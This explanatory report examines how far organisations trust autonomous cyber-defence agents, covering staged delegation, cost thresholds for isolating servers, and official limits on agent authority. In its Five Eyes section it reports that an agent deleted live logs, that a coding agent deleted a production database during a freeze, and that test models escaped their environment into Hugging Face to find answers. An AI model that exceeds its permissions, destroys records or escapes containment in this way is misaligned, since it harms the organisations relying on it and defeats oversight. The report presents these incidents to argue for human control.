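# Trust in autonomous cyber-defence systems: track records, audit logs and post-incident analysis

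## Autonomous cyber-defence systems and what it means to trust them

An autonomous cyber-defence system is software that detects attacks on computer systems and then chooses and carries out a response, with or without a person approving each action. It might block a web address, disable a user's account or cut a server off the network. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a 2023 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no single agreed definition of autonomous cyber defence and gives only a basic one, in which agents complete some of the tasks of human defenders.

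Organisations want autonomous cyber-defence systems because attacks can move faster than human responders and because more alerts arrive than analysts can read. They hesitate because a wrong response itself does damage. How much the software may do unattended depends on how much people trust it, and specialists disagree about what that trust should be based on: a record of reliable performance, fixed limits on the system's authority, or logs that others can audit.

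### One alert, from detection to containment

Medium and large organisations usually run a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors their systems and responds to attacks. Hubbard (2026), writing for the security-training organisation SANS, divides a SOC's work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats.

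Detection software raises an alert when it finds activity that matches a rule or departs from normal behaviour. The software may run on a single laptop or server, or on a central store of logs called a security information and event management (SIEM) system. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that alerts from individual machines trigger a response in 86% of security operations centres (SOCs), automated SIEM alerts in 78%, and reports from users in 77%.

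Triage means deciding whether an alert points to an intrusion or to a harmless event that matched the rule. Most alerts are harmless, but someone has to check each one. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the routine from fourteen months of fieldwork inside a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. The analyst looks up the suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services, then searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. Two more lookups match that machine's temporary network address to a particular device, and the device to its owner. Each query depends on the answer to the one before. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next, and only a small fraction of the time on the judgement itself.

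If the investigation confirms an attack, the SOC moves to containment: it isolates the machine, blocks the domain or disables the account.

Software can take part at any of these points, with different degrees of authority. It can recommend an action and leave the rest to a person, prepare the action and wait for approval, or act alone. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale of five levels, from manual to fully autonomous. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for their SOC only recommends. It runs the chain of lookups and drafts a report. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network.

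It makes more sense to set a level of autonomy for each kind of action than for a whole product. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security leaders do this in a table with a row for each workflow, and widen the AI's authority as it earns trust. The same agent could then close duplicate alerts alone but need approval before acting on a server.

### The server that may be under attack

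Suppose an agent with the authority to isolate servers detects, at two in the morning, that a process on a file server is renaming thousands of files a minute. This could be ransomware, malicious software that attackers use to encrypt files and demand payment for the key. Ransomware often gives each encrypted file a new extension. The renaming could also be part of an approved migration of the company's documents to a new naming scheme. The two can look much alike on the server. The information that distinguishes them may be in a change calendar that the agent cannot read, or known only to the administrator on duty.

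Practitioners already see milder versions of this. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

If the agent mistakes a migration for ransomware and isolates the server, it has acted on a false positive. Everyone who depends on the server loses access, the migration stops halfway, and staff must undo the isolation and check the state of the files. Dismissing real ransomware as a migration is a false negative, which lets encryption continue and possibly spread to other machines. Changing network connections afterwards does not restore the files. If the agent waits for a person's approval, any ransomware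 keeps encrypting files until that person answers.

Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about this trade-off. One analyst held that automated response was too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, and gave the example of an account locked by mistake, which an administrator can unlock the next day. The example favours the argument because a locked account is easy to put right, unlike a hospital's records server taken offline by mistake.

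A little arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the renaming is ransomware, *F* the cost of isolating a healthy server, and *M* the extra loss from leaving an infected one connected. Isolation is the cheaper choice on average when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed attack would do nineteen times as much harm as a needless isolation, the agent should isolate a server whenever the probability of infection is above 5%. If it would do only three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why it is hard to judge the agent by its results. With the threshold at 5%, an agent that correctly isolates servers at a probability of 10% will cut off nine healthy machines for each infected one, so its record will look terrible even though its decisions are sound.

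### From fixed rules to language-model agents

Unattended response is much older than the current agents. Intrusion-prevention systems sit in the path of network traffic and drop whatever matches a known attack pattern. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, a firewall had dropped the traffic behind four of the alerts on which the analysts and the agent disagreed before either looked at it. Rules of this kind are predictable, but Mohsin and colleagues recount that early rule-based SIEMs produced many false positives and did badly against attacks that nobody had yet described.

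SOCs then added scripted playbooks, run by SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms. A playbook is a set of conditions and actions written in advance. For the file server, it might isolate the machine and open a ticket if a process renames more than a thousand files in a minute. Newer endpoint tools can carry out the isolation themselves. The script will fire on every migration until somebody writes an exception. Frazer-Nash, the contractor for a British military research programme on autonomous defence, describes this as the general weakness of playbooks, which it says scale poorly and take little account of context or mission.

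That programme was one of several efforts to replace scripts with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Here it defends a simulated network and receives rewards for good outcomes. CSET's researchers judged the resulting agents "still rudimentary" in 2023. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, counted more than 60 research tasks in the British programme, which aimed to build a demonstrator that could respond to attacks on military systems by itself. A 2024 paper from the programme, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, reported that the approach was feasible on representative networks. Frazer-Nash describes a later demonstration on a military industrial control system.

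Moving these agents from the simulator to a working network has been the hard part. Dudman and Bull (2025) point out in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* that many of them would need retraining whenever the network's size or layout changed, which happens often in a real company. Their own work tries to remove that need. As late as November 2025, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Security Agency, held a workshop on what makes a good training environment.

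Agents built on large language models avoid part of the problem because the model already has general knowledge of logs, commands and attack techniques. A SOC connects it to its own tools without training it on a copy of the network. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tested a cautious version, in which several models had some freedom to choose actions within a defined pipeline. Banstola and colleagues' agent has more freedom. It alternates between reasoning about what information is missing and calling a tool to get it, until it can write up the case. For most of the deployment it ran on a 30-billion-parameter model, small enough for a single machine inside the SOC.

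The agent made errors of a kind that a playbook cannot make. One alert contained a reference link to a known piece of malware, included as documentation. The agent wrote its report as though that malware had been found on the computer, although its own search had found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign, but an agent with the power to isolate machines might have disconnected a healthy one because of the link.

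### How far unattended action has spread

By late 2026 most security operations centres (SOCs) used AI in some form, but few let it act alone. Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, published by SANS in June, found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), covers autonomy more directly. Among practitioners whose organisations use AI for security, 7% call their deployment fully autonomous, meaning that it runs with very little oversight. A larger share, 39%, use AI for automated incident response, but that figure does not separate actions that wait for approval from actions that do not. Asked where they were confident in AI decisions made without a human, 49% named threat classification, 37% incident response and 30% confirming that a threat is real. That last judgement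 matters most for the file server. A security vendor sponsored the survey, its author works at another company in the industry, and all 536 respondents came from organisations that were using or planning to use AI, so the figures are more likely to overstate adoption than to understate it.

In interviews that Thurner and colleagues conducted from January 2025 to April 2026, most practitioners rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The security chiefs among them were keener on automation, saying that nobody can handle the volume of alerts by hand. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language-model application that triages suspicious logins.

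Vendors' surveys give higher numbers, partly because they ask about different things. In a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells autonomous response, 14% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC could take some remedial actions independently. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Among executives, 18% reported independent action. The breakdown by job in Darktrace's *Chapter 3* gives 9% for both threat analysts and security architects, so the people closest to the work were about half as likely as executives to report it.

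*AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that 32% of organisations allow automated remediation without approval. The figure comes from a report by the company Kai that is largely about fixing known vulnerabilities, which is a different task from disconnecting a server during an attack. A Dropzone AI survey, covered in November in Kelly's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (2026), found that 39% of respondents use AI for autonomous investigations, which do not necessarily change any system. The same survey found that 55% of alerts are never investigated, which partly explains the demand for more automation.

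Plausibly, roughly 7% to 14% of organisations let AI carry out responses inside the SOC without approval. Usually, a human must approve them. These figures exclude older rule-based blocking.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary for this subject comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation, commonly because of false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left running it. The agent that disconnects nine healthy servers for each infected one may fall into disuse, even if its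 threshold is right.

These categories describe what people do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates behaviour from the attitude behind it. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent do so. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself, but Lee and See argue that these definitions confuse trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or self-confidence. An analyst with two hundred open alerts may have no time to check an isolation she doubts and approve it anyway, so a high approval rate is evidence of reliance and only indirectly of trust.

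Lee and See treat trustworthiness as the automation's actual capability, and trust as calibrated when it matches that capability. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until they ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

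Good calibration must also be specific. A person may trust one function of a system but not another, or trust it on an ordinary night but not on the weekend of a migration. Banstola and colleagues' data show this selective reliance. Across 108 tickets, analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%, so they accepted its evidence more readily than its judgement. Only six analysts took part, and they chose which alerts to give the agent, so the percentages describe one SOC's habits.

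Lee and See, building on earlier work by Lee and Moray, name three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, now and in the past: how reliable, predictable and able it is.
- **Process** is how it operates, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent.

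A track record is evidence about performance. If the agent has isolated forty servers and all were infected, there is reason to expect its next isolation to be right, at least if the case resembles those forty. Audit logs are mainly evidence about process. A log could show whether the agent checked the change calendar before isolating a server, which affects the grounds for trust even if the server was infected either way. However, a log may not capture all of the agent's reasoning. Purpose matters when a SOC uses an agent designed for office laptops on database servers.

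Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust is more stable when it has several bases, and can be volatile when it has only one. Confidence based only on a run of good outcomes may therefore fall quickly when the run ends.

Fixed limits on authority reduce the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. If the agent has no permission to isolate the payroll server, nobody needs to trust its judgement about whether to isolate it. These limits fit none of the three bases of trust, because they give no evidence about how good the system is.

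Calibrated trust is different from confidence calibration, which is a property of the agent. An agent's confidence is well calibrated if, among all the events to which it assigns an 80% chance of being ransomware, about 80% are ransomware. The threshold for isolating the file server depends on this calibration. If an agent reports 30% for events that are ransomware only 3% of the time, a 5% threshold will make it repeatedly isolate the server when it should have left it alone. Analysts who know that an agent exaggerates can still discount its reports and trust it about as much as it deserves. Analysts who read "probably ransomware" as "ransomware" will overtrust an agent even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

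Banstola and colleagues' agent erred on the side of doubt. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one detection rule, for a tunnelling service that students on a university network often use. The analysts knew this use was ordinary, but the agent had no tool for finding that out. The analysts' verdicts don't prove what happened on those machines, and the "uncertain" label has no probability attached, so these numbers cannot measure the agent's calibration. Analysts did correct for the agent's doubt, deleting its stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 tickets before filing the reports.

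## Gradual or rapid delegation of authority

Most designs for autonomous cyber-defence systems give the system more authority over time, but specialists disagree about how quickly this should happen. Some think a system should get each new power only after it has used the previous one well in the organisation's own network. Others reply that attackers already move faster than people can approve a response, so attacks will succeed while the organisation collects this evidence.

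### Earning authority in stages

On the gradual view, a new system should begin where its mistakes would do little harm, because it has no record in the network it will defend, however well it did in a vendor's demonstration. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from six months inside a multinational company's SOC, where two doctoral researchers worked alongside the analysts and built language-model tools with them. The analysts began as sceptics and ended as regular users, which the researchers attribute partly to introducing the tools in stages. The researchers also cite earlier work in which analysts preferred to delegate low-risk tasks first. But the tools helped with root-cause analysis, finding assets and writing queries, so the study provides little evidence about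 containment. The analysts' role in designing the tools may also have mattered more than the staging.

Gradual delegation to the agent that isolates servers would begin in shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live data but only records what it would have done. When a process starts renaming thousands of files, the agent logs a decision to isolate the server, with the time and its evidence, but the server stays connected and analysts handle the alert as usual. The team later compares the agent's log with the analysts' record to see which servers the agent would have cut off needlessly, which attacks it missed and how many minutes it would have saved. Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that only watches until staff have confirmed its accuracy. *AgentSOC* (2026), a prototype that ranks containment options by risk and business impact, has a dry-run mode that serves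 a similar purpose.

An agent in shadow mode takes no action on the network, so the SOC has to use rehearsals to find out whether the isolation command works on a given server, which applications fail when that server is isolated, and how long a rollback takes.

In the next stage, the agent recommends an isolation and an analyst approves or refuses it. Refusals are especially informative because the analyst can give a reason, such as a migration the agent could not have known about. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes an approval process for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. The approver sees the agent's rationale, the exact command and a preview of what it would change. Each approval expires and covers only that command, so the agent cannot reuse it on another server.

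After that, the agent may take reversible actions alone. It might start with office laptops and test machines, then move to ordinary file servers. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), another design for a SOC agent, lets software carry out reversible containment once a second "critic" agent has checked the evidence, but requires a person for any high-stakes, irreversible change to the network. Some actions are only partly reversible, though. An administrator may be able to reconnect a server in a minute but cannot recover the sales lost while it was offline.

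The last stage covers high-impact actions, such as isolating the payroll server or the machine that checks everyone's passwords. Many designs keep a human in charge at this stage. In Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2 autonomy, the software starts isolating ordinary machines when it detects malware but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* goes further and bars agents from carrying out deletions on live systems, even with approval. The Five Eyes governments have issued guidance on the separate question of whether some actions should stay off limits to autonomous systems however good their track record.

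Without written criteria, a SOC could promote its agent after one good month, or leave it in shadow mode indefinitely because nobody wants to sign the change. For the server agent, the criteria might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record the isolations it would have ordered | Sound decisions on past incidents | None |
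| Recommendation | Ask an analyst to approve an isolation | Few needless isolations in shadow mode | Its reports cite evidence that is false |
| Reversible action | Isolate laptops and ordinary servers | Analysts seldom refuse, and a rehearsed rollback works | Several wrong isolations in a month, or a failed rollback |
| High-impact action | Isolate critical servers | A sound record on ordinary servers, and a tested backup for each critical one | Any wrong isolation |

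These entries are only illustrations. Words such as "few" and "sound" would need to be replaced with numbers, and those numbers depend on how much a clean record can prove.

The designs described here cover promotion in more detail than demotion. The clearest rule for taking authority away is the "circuit breaker" in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which hands the incident to a human after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated attempts at something that policy forbids, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. If the server agent isolated a machine for sending data to a suspicious address, and the same traffic then appeared from a second machine and a third, such a breaker would stop the agent from isolating machine after machine across the network. The breaker applies only to the current incident, so a lasting demotion requires someone to change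 the agent's permissions.

### A formula for earned autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues tie their five levels of autonomy to trust with a formula. They score task complexity, risk and trust from 0 to 1, and define autonomy as

autonomy = 1 − (*λ*₁ × complexity + *λ*₂ × risk) × (1 − trust),

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights between 0 and 1. Trust is itself a weighted average of three things: how well the system explains itself, its performance history, and its certainty. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 minus autonomy.

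At Level 1 (scores of about 0.2 to 0.4), the system only advises. At Level 2 (0.4 to 0.6), it acts with approval. At Level 3 (0.7 to 0.8), it may act alone in defined cases. At Level 4 (0.9 and above), people mainly handle auditing and policy.

In an invented example, isolating a file server has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8, and both weights are 0.5. An agent with a trust score of 0.3 then gets an autonomy of 0.58, which is Level 2. At a trust of 0.6 it gets 0.76 and moves to Level 3, and at 0.9 it gets 0.94 and reaches Level 4. If both weights are 1 instead, the agent with a trust of 0.6 gets only 0.52 and stays at Level 2. Whether the agent may isolate the server by itself therefore depends on the weights, which Mohsin and colleagues never set. They describe the trust a task requires only in words, as high for blocking a known malicious address, medium for sorting phishing emails,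 and low for investigating a previously unknown exploit, where a human does most of the work.

The formula has two other awkward properties. When trust reaches 1, autonomy is also 1, whatever the risk, so enough trust would justify letting the agent disconnect anything. The formula also responds weakly to failure. If the three components of trust have equal weight and all start at 0.9, a drop in the performance score to 0.3 lowers trust only to 0.7. In the example with weights of 0.5, autonomy would then be 0.82, still above the range for Level 3.

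Mohsin and colleagues demonstrated the framework in a cyber range (a simulated network for exercises) modelled on a seaport. Four attackers faced ten defenders, who worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI model. CyberAlly operated mostly at Level 2. Analysts checked all its output at first, then let it handle routine alerts and some isolations with less supervision, though they sometimes had to reverse unintended blocks. The paper reports that investigation time fell from three hours to one, and false positives from 70% to 35%. The exercise is evidence that analysts can work with an assistant whose role grows, but it did not test the thresholds. The paper reports no measurement of trust, and nobody appears to have used the formula to decide when CyberAlly should gain authority.

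Evidence on the later stages is generally thin. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and cloud operations, finds the strongest evidence for read-only assistance and diagnosis, and much less for agents that change systems. It warns that autonomy that works under controlled conditions may fail in operation. This is a reason for caution, but also a problem for the gradual view, because the evidence will stay thin until somebody lets agents make changes.

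### The case for moving faster

The first argument for rapid delegation is that human approval may be too slow. If an intruder can spread from one machine to the next in minutes, and a person needs longer than that to notice an alert, investigate it and approve a response, then requiring approval means accepting that some attacks will spread. The second is that serious attacks are rare in any one organisation, so an agent may take years to build a convincing record against them, and attackers will change their methods in the meantime.

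Software can be fast enough. In 100 trial runs, *SENTINEL-RL* took about six seconds to handle an incident from start to finish, and 60% of that time went on writing the explanation. *PocketAgents* (2026), which presents a library of defensive agents, notes that attackers can outpace manual triage and places much of the difficulty in deciding which suspicious behaviour software may safely act on.

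Security executives make the argument for rapid delegation most often. Adam Meyers, an executive at CrowdStrike, which sells automated protection, says that "security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win" (CrowdStrike, 2026). Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair at machine speed. Britain's Security Minister has also made the argument, saying "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy" (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026).

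Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), the British military research programme mentioned earlier, has made a similar case for longer, and its predicted timetable has shortened. In October 2023 Revell wrote that attacks on defence systems would outgrow what humans alone could manage "in 10-15 years' time". By May 2025, Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) expected this to happen "soon", though for cyber-attacks in general. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter Feb 2025* (2025) gives the programme's aspiration as "'Full Auto' Cyber Defence".

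Many of these speakers have commercial interests. CrowdStrike earns money from automated response, and Frazer-Nash led the programme's research on defensive agents under a government contract. Commercial interests can also favour caution. QinetiQ, another contractor, developed the programme's method for testing agents, and its *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* presents robust testing as essential before deployment.

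### How fast intrusions spread

The usual measure of attackers' speed is breakout time, the interval between their first access and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives a similar average of 34 minutes for 2025, with the fastest breakouts at four minutes.

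Both companies sell detection and response, and there seems to be no comparable series from a government agency or a university. Their averages agree fairly well, which is mildly reassuring. But breakout time can be measured only when an intrusion spreads, so the averages leave out every attack that never got past the first machine, whether or not defenders stopped it.

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A handover does not require the attack to have spread to a second machine. The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group can then use them whenever it likes, as Mandiant's *M-Trends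 2026 Report* (2026) explains, so 22 seconds is not the time until ransomware starts.

Other intrusions are slow. In the same investigations, the median time attackers went unnoticed in a network rose from 11 days to 14, and was 122 days for espionage. The victim's own organisation found the first evidence in only 52% of cases. An agent that isolates a machine six seconds after an alert can't help while there is no alert, which may be for two weeks. Against these intruders, better detection and longer searches matter more than faster approval.

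The figures support acting quickly once an alert exists. An analyst who responds within five minutes will act before the average breakout but not before the fastest. An administrator woken by the SOC at two in the morning may be too late for both. Mandiant advises defenders to remove an intruder during the initial infection, while the attack affects a single system and before the second group starts working in it by hand. But the need for speed does not imply that the agent should have the same authority over every machine.

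### Acting at once or waiting for approval

The earlier calculation compared isolating a server with leaving an infected one connected. Here the alternative is to wait for a person, who will then make the right decision. The loss from a missed attack therefore gives way to a smaller amount, *D*, the extra damage that an attack does during the wait. With *p* again the probability that the alert is real, and *C* the cost of a wrong isolation, acting at once is better when

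*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

The amounts here are illustrative. If *D* is 500,000 dollars and wrongly isolating an ordinary server costs 20,000 dollars, the threshold is about 4%, so the agent should act even on a fairly weak suspicion. If the server is critical and wrongly isolating it costs 2 million dollars, the threshold is 80%, even though the attack, the delay and the agent are the same.

The threshold also depends on how long the person takes. If the damage grows by 10,000 dollars a minute, a 50-minute wait gives the *D* of 500,000, while a two-minute wait costs only 20,000:

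| | Person answers in 2 minutes | Person answers in 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server (*C* = 20,000) | 50% | 4% |
| Critical server (*C* = 2 million) | 99% | 80% |

An organisation could reasonably give its agent more authority at night than during the day. It could also pay for a night shift, which would reduce the need for autonomy.

The calculation so far assumes a careful approver. The survey of network and cloud operations lists several reasons to doubt this, including review fatigue and rubber-stamping. If the person catches only half of the agent's false alarms, waiting for approval still takes time but avoids only half of the harm from wrong isolations, and the threshold for the critical server drops from 80% to 67%.

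The same amounts also help estimate the cost of a long trial. Suppose an organisation's ordinary servers suffer two real attacks a year, and each does an extra 500,000 dollars of damage because humans handle the response. A year in shadow mode then costs a million dollars, as much as fifty wrong isolations of ordinary servers. If the two attacks hit critical servers instead, the same million is only half the cost of one wrong isolation. A short trial therefore makes sense for the ordinary servers, and a long one for the critical servers.

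A record helps the SOC judge whether the agent's estimates of *p* are accurate. Suppose the agent reports a 90% chance of ransomware in cases where the true figure is 60%. For an ordinary server the error is harmless, because 60% is still far above the 4% threshold for acting. Acting at once costs 8,000 dollars on average, and waiting costs 300,000. For a critical server the threshold is 80%, so the error leads the agent to act when it should wait. Acting then costs 800,000 dollars on average, against the same 300,000 for waiting. A SOC can tolerate an agent that overestimates *p* on ordinary servers, but it needs good evidence about the agent's probabilities before it lets the agent act on critical ones.

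Low thresholds carry a different risk: isolating many healthy machines at once may do more harm than the sum of the individual outages. An office can tolerate losing one file server for an hour, but could have to close if it lost forty together. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes limiting the number of changes an agent may make in a given period, which would keep a series of minor mistakes from causing serious disruption.

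### Where the two views still conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different actions in mind. Mandiant's advice to act before an attack spreads mostly concerns initial infections on single machines, often after someone has clicked on a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update. Wrongly isolating one of these machines does little harm. The gradual designs usually reserve human approval for more disruptive actions. *AgentSOC*, for instance, requires it only for high-risk actions. Its designers expect this to build analysts' trust before full automation, but they do not report measuring whether it does.

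British government plans combine both positions. The National Cyber Security Centre, citing the speed of attacks, wants a "Cyber Shield" in which some AI agents probe important networks for weaknesses while others defend them in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the rollout will follow a "test, iterate, scale" approach with no timeline, and that the organisations that own the networks will control the agents. ARCD followed a similar course. It discussed "Full Auto", but the concepts that Frazer-Nash described as ready for use in early 2025 were for supporting human defenders.

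The conflict remains where a wrong isolation and a delay are both very expensive. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups now target backups, identity services and the software that runs many virtual servers on one machine, so that victims cannot recover without paying. A whole company depends on these systems. If an attack on one of them would do 20 million dollars of extra damage while the agent waits, and a wrong isolation still costs 2 million, the threshold falls to 9%, from 80% when the extra damage was 500,000 dollars. Two sensible security chiefs could disagree about which damage figure is more realistic, and breakout times will not settle the question because they measure how quickly an attack spreads, not how much harm it does.

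Sometimes a SOC can avoid the dispute by making the action smaller. *PocketAgents* requires that a recommendation such as "block the suspicious host" specify the action, its target and its scope before anything changes. On the critical file server, the agent might suspend only the account that is renaming files and leave everyone else connected. If this reduces the cost of a mistake from 2 million dollars to 100,000, and delay would cost 500,000, the threshold falls from 80% to about 17%. This works only if suspending the account stops the encryption, which the SOC would have to confirm in a rehearsal.

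## Limits that hold however good the record

An agent that suspends one account instead of isolating a whole server does less damage when it is wrong, though it is no more accurate. Some specialists would base most of the case for safety on measures like this. They doubt that anyone can measure an agent's judgement well enough to rely on it, so they would rather limit the damage it can do. The agent should act only within fixed limits, staff should be able to undo its actions, and somebody should always be able to stop it. A good record can justify more freedom within those limits, but it does not justify removing them.

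### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official statement of this view is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber-security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote it, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. It covers agents built on language models in any line of work, including those used in a SOC.

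The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say that methods for testing agents are immature and that an agent may behave differently during evaluation. Until this improves, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent that installs security patches write access to whole file systems. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, a problem that years of successful patching would not have revealed.

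The agencies want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They say an agent should not carry out a high-impact action without that approval, and that a person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. When the situation is uncertain, they want the agent to stop and refer the matter to a human. Stopping is a sensible default for an agent that issues refunds, but it is less clearly safe for a cyber-defence agent, because ransomware may keep encrypting a file server while the agent waits.

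The guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an agent gains autonomy after good evaluations and loses some after failures. It also recommends trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly. But it does not exempt agents with high scores from human approval of high-impact actions.

A companion document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. It also recommends that a human approve "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a server satisfies the first rule if the SOC has approved that kind of action in advance, but it also changes the state of the network. The two rules are compatible only if approving a category of action in advance counts as human approval.

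Two incidents help explain why the agencies want technical limits as well as instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The users recovered the data from a snapshot, and the vendor responded by separating test data from live data and improving rollback. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which models left their test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software, and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to find the answers. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. The second incident also shows that technical limits can fail, since the models got past the one around them.

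### The permitted set in SecODD

The Five Eyes guidance leaves each organisation to work out which actions are low-risk. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a paper from South Korea's National Security Research Institute and Soongsil University, offers a way to write this down. It borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the conditions in which the car may drive itself. A car might be allowed to do so only on motorways in dry weather.

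For a defensive agent, the limits have four dimensions: the assets it may touch (*A*), the times at which it may act (*T*), the sensitivity of the data involved (*D*) and the responses it may use (*P*). The permitted set is a subset of all the combinations, *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*. Working with combinations lets a SOC allow the isolation of laptops at any hour but the isolation of file servers only when no migration is under way. The worked example in the paper, for a large company, looks roughly like this:

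| | Inside the limits | Outside the limits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live production, sandboxed accounts | Live administrative roles, customer-facing services | Two people must approve an action outside the limits |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes | The agent only advises if its information about changes is missing or stale |
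| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | Sensitive sessions need explicit authorisation beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across customers | A forbidden action costs the deployment its due-care status |

A SOC can firmly enforce some of these limits by withholding credentials. But a rule against acting during migrations works only if the agent, or the software that checks its requests, has information showing that a migration is happening.

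### Control states and the chance of a timely override

Kang and colleagues also define four control states, which determine how much the agent may do at a given moment:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and a human approves it.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts alone, but the SOC must be able to undo the action within a set time, such as a few minutes for a quarantined machine.
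- **High-impact automated:** the agent takes a serious action that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards.
- **Halt:** the agent stops work and keeps only minimal authority.

Alarms, human overrides and failed software updates can move the agent between states. The high-impact state is more permissive than the Five Eyes guidance appears to be, because actions can be authorised in advance instead of approved individually. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Kang and colleagues require two people to approve actions that affect identity systems, customer-facing assets or policy shared between customers.

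To make human oversight measurable, they define an intervention probability:

*P*(intervention) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a time limit *τ*, given the control state and the time.

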